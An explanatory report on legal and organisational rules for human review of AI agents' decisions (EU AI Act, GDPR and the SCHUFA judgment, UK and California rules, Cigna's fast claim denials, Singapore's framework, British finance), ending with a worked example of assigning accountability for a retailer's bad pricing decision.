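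The AI Act is unusual among laws in expressly mentioning automation bias, but the duty it attaches is weak. The provider only has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, for example with a warning on the screen or in the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that the duty would be hard to enforce. A provider has no control over an employer that gives a recruiter 60 applications an hour. The employer's duty under Article 26 to support its overseers is probably a better basis for challenging that workload, although the article sets no workload limit.

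Even the garden-chair retailer must take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI, because this duty applies to providers and deployers of any AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, softened the duty, and companies do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of knowledge.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for the listed uses, including hiring and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A provider that replaces the language model inside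 its hiring agent every few months may find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

The European Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline on Article 14.

### When a score is already the decision

The postponement does not affect the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

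Human involvement therefore matters more under the GDPR than under the AI Act. Adding a reviewer doesn't change whether a hiring agent is high-risk under the AI Act, but it does take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR if the reviewer actually makes that decision. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related way around the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that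 its business partners made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly to include a calculated probability. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". If a lender relies so heavily on the score, the score already affects the person significantly. The court added that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

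### Recommendations that reviewers almost always accept

Suppose a bank's agent recommends refusing 1,000 consumer loans a month, and reviewers accept 97% of these refusals. The reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the agent's recommendation may already be the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment this way, saying that human involvement does not make the decision a human one if people follow the score almost every time.

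That reading goes somewhat further than the judgment. The court did not examine what the bank's employees did with the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court's conclusion depended on a factual finding about how strongly lenders relied on the scores. The court's argument about a gap in protection also concerned two separate companies. A bank that runs its own agent can obtain the information an applicant needs, so the argument is weaker in that case.

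Careful and careless reviewers could both accept 97% of the refusals, so the bank needs other evidence that its reviewers decide for themselves, such as how often they catch planted errors or records of facts they found outside the agent's summary. Even that evidence might not be enough if a court looked only at how often the outcome matched the recommendation.

The bank should also count refusals separately. If the agent recommends 900 loans and 100 refusals, and the reviewers overturn 50 of the loans but none of the refusals, they accept 95% of its recommendations overall. But they accept 100% of the refusals, so review does not change the result for any applicant the agent recommended refusing.

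### Human involvement in the UK and California

Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition in Article 22 with more permissive rules in UK law on 5 February 2026. Companies may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, including a way to challenge the result. The rules remain strict for sensitive information such as health data.

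A decision counts as solely automated in the UK if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires companies to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. According to Hogan Lovells, a final version was expected that summer. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the test for employers as active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Hearing an appeal afterwards is a safeguard, but it does not make the original decision a human one.

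California's definition is more specific. The state's privacy agency adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

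| | EU (GDPR) | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as human involvement | Not defined; the SCHUFA judgment looks at how strongly the decision follows the score | Active and genuine influence before the decision takes effect, with authority to change it | Understanding the output, analysing it with other relevant information, and authority to change the decision |
| What follows without it | A prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, and stricter rules for sensitive data | Duties to give notice, explain the decision and, with exceptions, let people opt out |

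A recruiter might have full authority to overrule a hiring agent but read only its summary and reject an applicant without opening the CV. This review would probably fail California's test, because the CV is obviously relevant to the decision. The British test is less precise, but a regulator could reasonably conclude that the recruiter was not genuinely involved.

None of these laws sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A recruiter who understands the agent's output, reads the CV and has the power to reject the recommendation can still miss most of the agent's mistakes. The legal tests concern whether the reviewer was in a position to decide, which is easier to prove than whether they decided well.

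Many employers may fail even these tests. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on recruitment tools alone, without effective human oversight. An ICO impact assessment (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

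### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known example of very fast approval comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on the insurer Cigna's PXDX program. The program compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna considered acceptable for it, and flagged claims that did not match. A company doctor then signed the denials. According to internal documents ProPublica had seen, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting the denials in batches of 50.

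At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. They would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, the time the garden-chair retailer allows for a price cut. The average is also a poor guide to the time spent on any single claim, because a doctor who submits a batch in one click may not have looked at most of it.

Cigna disputed the report, describing PXDX as simple sorting software that did not use AI and that sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the review took place after treatment and so did not stop anyone from receiving care, but a patient could still be left with the bill.

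Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They allege that the company denied insurance claims in bulk although their health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the legal claims and allowed others to proceed. A judge at that stage assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not establish that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim or that Cigna broke the law.

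If the reported figure is right, the doctors had the authority to change each decision but no time to use it. They could not have analysed the claim and the patient's other records, as California's new definition requires, and it is hard to see how their involvement was active and genuine. A doctor might have studied the list of acceptable treatments carefully before approving it, which would help justify the rule, but the 300,000 decisions made by applying that rule would still not be individual medical decisions.

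Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has required health insurers to have a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional decide whether care is medically necessary, and software may not deny care on that ground. The law specifies who must decide, but if a doctor signed a batch of denials, one could still question whether the doctor had decided anything.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

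The legal scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. All assumed that people could notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the research suggested that people mostly cannot.

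Green's main concern was that, because of this false assumption, a government agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and reassure the public that an official makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor then avoid responsibility for the algorithm, and the official takes the blame for failing at an impossible task. Green proposed that agencies should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

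*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* similarly argues that Article 14 does not seriously address people's tendency to check a system less as it becomes more accurate. The economist Johannes Walter, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

One reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list others, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity and slowing a process down. They argue that lawmakers should state which of these they want, because each requires different skills and working conditions. For example, a bank employee who handles appeals has an advantage over one who approves routine refusals, because the applicant can provide facts that the AI agent never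 had and the employee sees only disputed cases. Green's evidence does not show that this kind of review fails.

The AI Act also avoids part of Green's criticism, because a provider cannot escape the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, by adding a reviewer. The Act aims oversight particularly at the risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements. The criticism applies more strongly to Article 22 and to the British and Californian rules, under which adding a person can release a company from most of the duties. It also applies in part to the AI Act, which does not require providers or deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

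Newer evidence mostly supports Green's doubts about what reviewers can do. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested oversight by 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias but were still affected by the participants' own prejudices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

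The experiment did not test any law, and nobody had trained the participants to look for discrimination or checked their work afterwards. A deployer that did both might get better results. The AI Act's oversight duties for hiring and lending do not apply until December 2027, so evidence of their practical effect is still some years away.

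## How can a company divide accountability among its people?

The law mostly holds the company as a whole accountable and lets it decide which of its people must explain a bad decision. A fair division depends on what each person could know and what they could change. At the garden-chair retailer, a reviewer who spends five minutes on one proposal can notice a wrong price but can't tell that the agent's forecasts have been too high all month.

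| Role | Can know | Can control | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who permits the use (here, the commercial director) | The agent's overall results and the staff that review needs | Whether the company uses the agent, and the budget for review | The decision to use it, and enough people to supervise it |
| Process owner | Fault rates, catch rates and the length of the queue | What the agent may propose, its limits, the routing and the daily workload | Limits and a workload that fit the evidence |
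| Team that builds and monitors the agent | How the agent works, where its data come from and how far its forecasts miss | Data feeds, model versions, automatic checks and alerts | Checks that work, and prompt reports of known weaknesses |
| Reviewer | What the screen shows and what a few minutes of checking reveal | Whether a single proposal takes effect | A careful check of that proposal |
| Internal audit | Any record it asks for, usually afterwards | What it examines and reports | An accurate report on whether the others' controls work |

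If the retailer buys its agent, the provider has much of the knowledge in the third row. Someone at the retailer still has to compare the forecasts with sales, because the provider may never see the sales figures.

### Should accountability follow authority?

A common management principle is that people should answer for the decisions they have the power to make. It protects reviewers from becoming moral crumple zones, because a reviewer who cannot change the daily target does not have to defend it. It also stops executives from passing responsibility for using the agent to whoever clicks "approve".

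The principle leaves a gap when one person knows about a problem and another has the power to fix it. An engineer may know that the agent's forecasts are poor for new products but have no power to stop it from handling those products. The process owner has that power but doesn't know about the problem. The engineer made no decision, and the process owner can plead ignorance. The company can close this gap by requiring the engineer to report known weaknesses in writing, and the process owner to ask for these reports and respond to them.

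An agent can also change without anyone at the company deciding to change it, which leaves a gap in accountability. If the provider replaces the agent's language model over a weekend, nobody at the retailer has approved the agent that proposes Monday's price cuts. IMDA, the Singapore government agency, recommends deciding in advance which events require a new review, such as a different model, a change in the business or worse results. A small change to the agent's instructions might need only a light review, and a new model a full one.

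Authority can also overlap. The commercial director decides how many reviewers there are, and the process owner decides how many proposals they receive. If the reviewers are overloaded, each manager can blame the other. It helps to ask the process owner to show that they reduced the agent's output or reported the overload, and to ask the director to show how they responded to the report.

Internal audit is an exception to the principle. Auditors should have no authority over the queue, because otherwise they would be checking their own decisions. They answer only for what they examined and how accurately they reported it.

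### Singapore's framework for AI agents

IMDA published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and revised it in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It illustrates how a company might allocate duties among four groups:

- Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the overall approach to risk.
- Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it.
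- Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and test the agent against attacks.
- Users use the agent responsibly, attend training, follow company policy and report problems.

A reviewer in an approval queue belongs to the last group, whose listed duties don't include judging proposals. The illustration also has no separate place for internal audit.

A case study from the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore describes an arrangement closer to an approval queue, in which agents draft sections of internal reports and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. A "use case owner", who resembles the process owner, is accountable for responsible use and for making sure that human oversight is in place. A risk team advises on controls. The development team builds and monitors the software and manages changes of model, so that users do not have to. The case study gives no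 results, so it does not show how well the specialists check.

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and also when the agent behaves unusually. One of its examples is a delivery route twice as long as the median. For the retailer, the equivalent might be a price cut twice as deep as any earlier cut on the same product. IMDA also suggests letting users set further limits.

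In January, IMDA advised companies to audit human oversight regularly but did not explain how. The May version of its guidance suggests measuring how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate or a short response time may be a sign of careless approval. IMDA also suggests looking for people whose decisions differ greatly from the norm.

Like approval rates, these measures can help an auditor decide where to look, but they can't identify who is careless. If only one of the retailer's two reviewers is careful, their decisions will differ, but the difference doesn't show which one is careless, so planted errors are better evidence.

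The framework also recommends giving every agent its own identity and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A link to another agent is useful only if the chain ends with a person, and a link to a department is not much better unless everyone knows who answers for that department.

The framework is voluntary, so companies can ignore all of this advice. In May 2026 the Singaporean member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would cause the government to replace it with enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its answer, MDDI (2026), the ministry for digital development, described the framework as guidance and promised to keep adjusting it with sector regulators. The ministry also said companies should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, but it did not say what would lead the government to make the rules compulsory.

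### Named managers in British finance

British financial firms already have to identify their senior decision-makers and make clear what each is responsible for. The regime that requires this began in 2016 in response to problems that emerged during the financial crisis, according to the Bank of England's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and many firms also keep a map of how these fit together. The *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) by the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators that enforce the regime, kept it but reduced some of the administrative burden, mostly from 24 April 2026.

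The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take the steps reasonably expected of them to prevent a breach of the rules. The regulator therefore cannot act on a bad result alone and has to consider what the manager did beforehand, which makes this a form of process accountability.

There is no separate senior manager role for AI, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, so accountability stays with the managers who already run the business. If a bank uses an agent to recommend loans, the executive in charge of lending is accountable for its use and cannot pass that accountability to a head of AI. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the objection that this places an undue burden on managers who do not fully understand the technology. The FCA considers it reasonable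 to expect them to understand it. That expectation is fair if managers can refuse to use an agent that nobody can explain well enough.

It is less clear which steps are reasonable. In a January 2026 speech quoted by the software company Aveni, the FCA's Sheldon Mills asked what "reasonable steps" look like when the model "updates weekly". The same month, a parliamentary committee called for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on the assurance expected from senior managers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the April response referred to the FCA's 2024 AI Update, which explains how existing rules apply to AI.

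A retailer has no such regulator, but it can use the same kind of written statements. Agreeing on one page for each role before the agent starts work would prevent many arguments after a failure.

### Independent checks on models

Banks also have experience checking the models behind their decisions. Under US guidance from 2011, they were expected to have models validated by people who had not built them. Three federal agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. But it is more relaxed about where in the organisation these people work, because the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure. Internal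 audit normally examines whether the validation is rigorous rather than repeating it.

The new guidance does not require independent validation of AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, confirms that the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. Even for the models it does cover, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the old framework did not fit language models but that removing it without a replacement was risky.

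The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers human approval for consequential decisions, clear accountability and records good enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that examiners may consider whether overseers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene, and whether a single validation is enough for a system whose model or instructions keep changing.

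This framework creates no new requirements either, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes the framework's language as largely permissive. But Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that US regulators have already asked banks how they monitor and approve agents' actions and whether they can audit agents' decisions. Banks may therefore still feel pressure to comply.

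At the retailer, the analyst who compares predictions with sales would provide an effective challenge. The analyst should not report to the team that built the agent or earn a bonus for expanding its use. They also need enough influence to get the agent paused, because otherwise people could ignore their warnings.

### The decision record

Suppose the agent proposes cutting the price of a parasol from 150 euros to 100 because the stock data list 300 of them. At 150 euros, the retailer expects to sell 100 and pass the other 200 to a dealer for 60 euros each, for 27,000 euros in total. At 100 euros, it expects to sell all 300 for 30,000 euros, a gain of 3,000. But the stock count is three weeks old, and a hotel has since bought 200 parasols. The remaining 100 would have sold at full price, so the cut loses 100 × 50 = 5,000 euros. A reviewer approves the price cut, which is the 80th proposal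 of the day.

The record of this decision might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Pricing agent 3.2; language model of 2 June; instructions version 14 |
| Data used | Stock count of 21 May; till records up to 10 June; last summer's price test |
| Recommendation as shown | Saved copy of the screen, including "300 in stock (21 May)" |
| Predicted effect | 3,000 euros more profit; 90% range from 800 to 5,200 |
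| Reviewer | Reviewer B, 80th proposal of the day |
| Time spent | 50 seconds on 11 June, from 16:41:10 to 16:42:00; did not open the warehouse record |
| Edits | None |
| Reason | "High stock" |
| Later result | Sold out at 100 euros after 100 sales; estimated loss of 5,000 euros |

The software should save the screen itself, because the stock data behind it will change. Running the agent again is no substitute, since a language model can give a different answer to the same request.

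This record is good evidence that the screen showed an old date and that someone using Reviewer B's account approved the cut after 50 seconds. It cannot prove that Reviewer B read the screen, that high stock was the real reason for approving, or, if colleagues share passwords, that Reviewer B was at the computer. The unopened warehouse record is more informative than the 50 seconds, because reviewing a simple proposal may take less than a minute, but nobody can confirm a stock count without looking it up. The loss is an estimate that assumes all 100 parasols would have sold at 150 euros.

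### Records and the monitoring of employees

A record that helps explain a decision also lets a manager watch an employee minute by minute. If reviewers expect the company to rank them by response time, they may leave proposals open longer than they need to or paste in longer reasons, which makes the record worse evidence.

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a clear purpose for collecting personal data, may collect only what that purpose requires and may not keep it longer than necessary. In Germany, the works council also has a say over software that can monitor employees. If the retailer used AI to rate its reviewers from these records, that system could count as high-risk under the AI Act because it would evaluate workers.

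The retailer can meet most of its needs without recording keystrokes or webcam images. The process owner could normally see only team figures, and open one reviewer's records only to investigate a particular fault. That reviewer should be able to read the records and add an explanation. But with only two reviewers, team figures give little privacy, because each can work out the other's results from the average.

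Deciding how long to keep the record is harder, because IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the evidence of an agent's failures, while privacy law favours deleting personal data. The retailer could remove the reviewer's name after a year and keep the rest. It could still study the agent's mistakes but would no longer know which reviewer to ask about them.

### Who answers for the parasol?

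Suppose the process owner had set a daily limit of 80 proposals per reviewer, so Reviewer B was within the limit. The table shows which questions each person must answer in that case, and how the questions change if the limit was 60 or if the stock count was right but the sales forecast was wrong.

| Role | Old stock count, limit of 80 | Old stock count, limit of 60 | Wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
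| Reviewer | Why did you miss the date? | Why did you continue, and could you have stopped? | Did anything on the screen cast doubt on the forecast? |
| Team that builds and monitors the agent | Why did the software accept a three-week-old count? | Why did it also deliver a 61st proposal? | Were earlier forecasts too high, and whom did you tell? |
| Process owner | What evidence supports a limit of 80? | Did you allow the extra work, and why? | Why did you let the agent rely on these forecasts? |
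| Commercial director | Why did you consider two reviewers enough? | Did you know about the overload, and what did you do? | What rate of error did you accept? |
| Internal audit | Had you tested the check for old data? | Had reviewers passed the limit before, and did you report it? | Had anyone independent tested the forecasts? |

With a limit of 80, the team that built the agent has the most to explain, because a simple rule against old stock counts would have stopped this proposal and any others based on the same count. Reviewer B also made a mistake by missing the date, which was on the screen. But one missed date among 80 proposals is weak evidence of how carefully someone works, and their results on planted errors would be fairer evidence. The process owner can justify the limit if those results show that reviewers catch as many faults late in the day as early on, but if nobody has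 measured this, the limit was a guess.

Suppose the limit was 60, but a colleague was ill and the process owner told Reviewer B to clear the backlog. The process owner then bears most of the responsibility for the missed date, because they could have paused the agent or let some proposals expire. If the process owner had asked for temporary help and the director had refused it while insisting on the same output, the director has to justify that choice. If Reviewer B had instead chosen to exceed the limit in order to take Friday off, Reviewer B bears more of the responsibility. In each case, the team still has to explain why the software accepted the old count. Exceeding the limit doesn't prove that tiredness caused the mistake, since Reviewer B might have missed the same date at the start of the day.

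The answers change more if the forecast was wrong. Suppose all 300 parasols were in the warehouse, but the lower price attracted no new buyers. The retailer sells 100 for 100 euros each and the other 200 to the dealer, taking in 22,000 euros instead of 27,000. The loss is again 5,000 euros, but Reviewer B could hardly have prevented it, because every fact on the screen was correct.

What the team has to explain depends on how reliable its earlier forecasts were. If 176 of the last 200 results fell within their 90% ranges, one bad miss is a risk that the director and the process owner accepted when they approved the agent, and it may be nobody's fault. If only 120 did, the team should have warned the process owner that the ranges were unreliable. If it did, the process owner has to explain why the agent could still propose cutting a price by a third.
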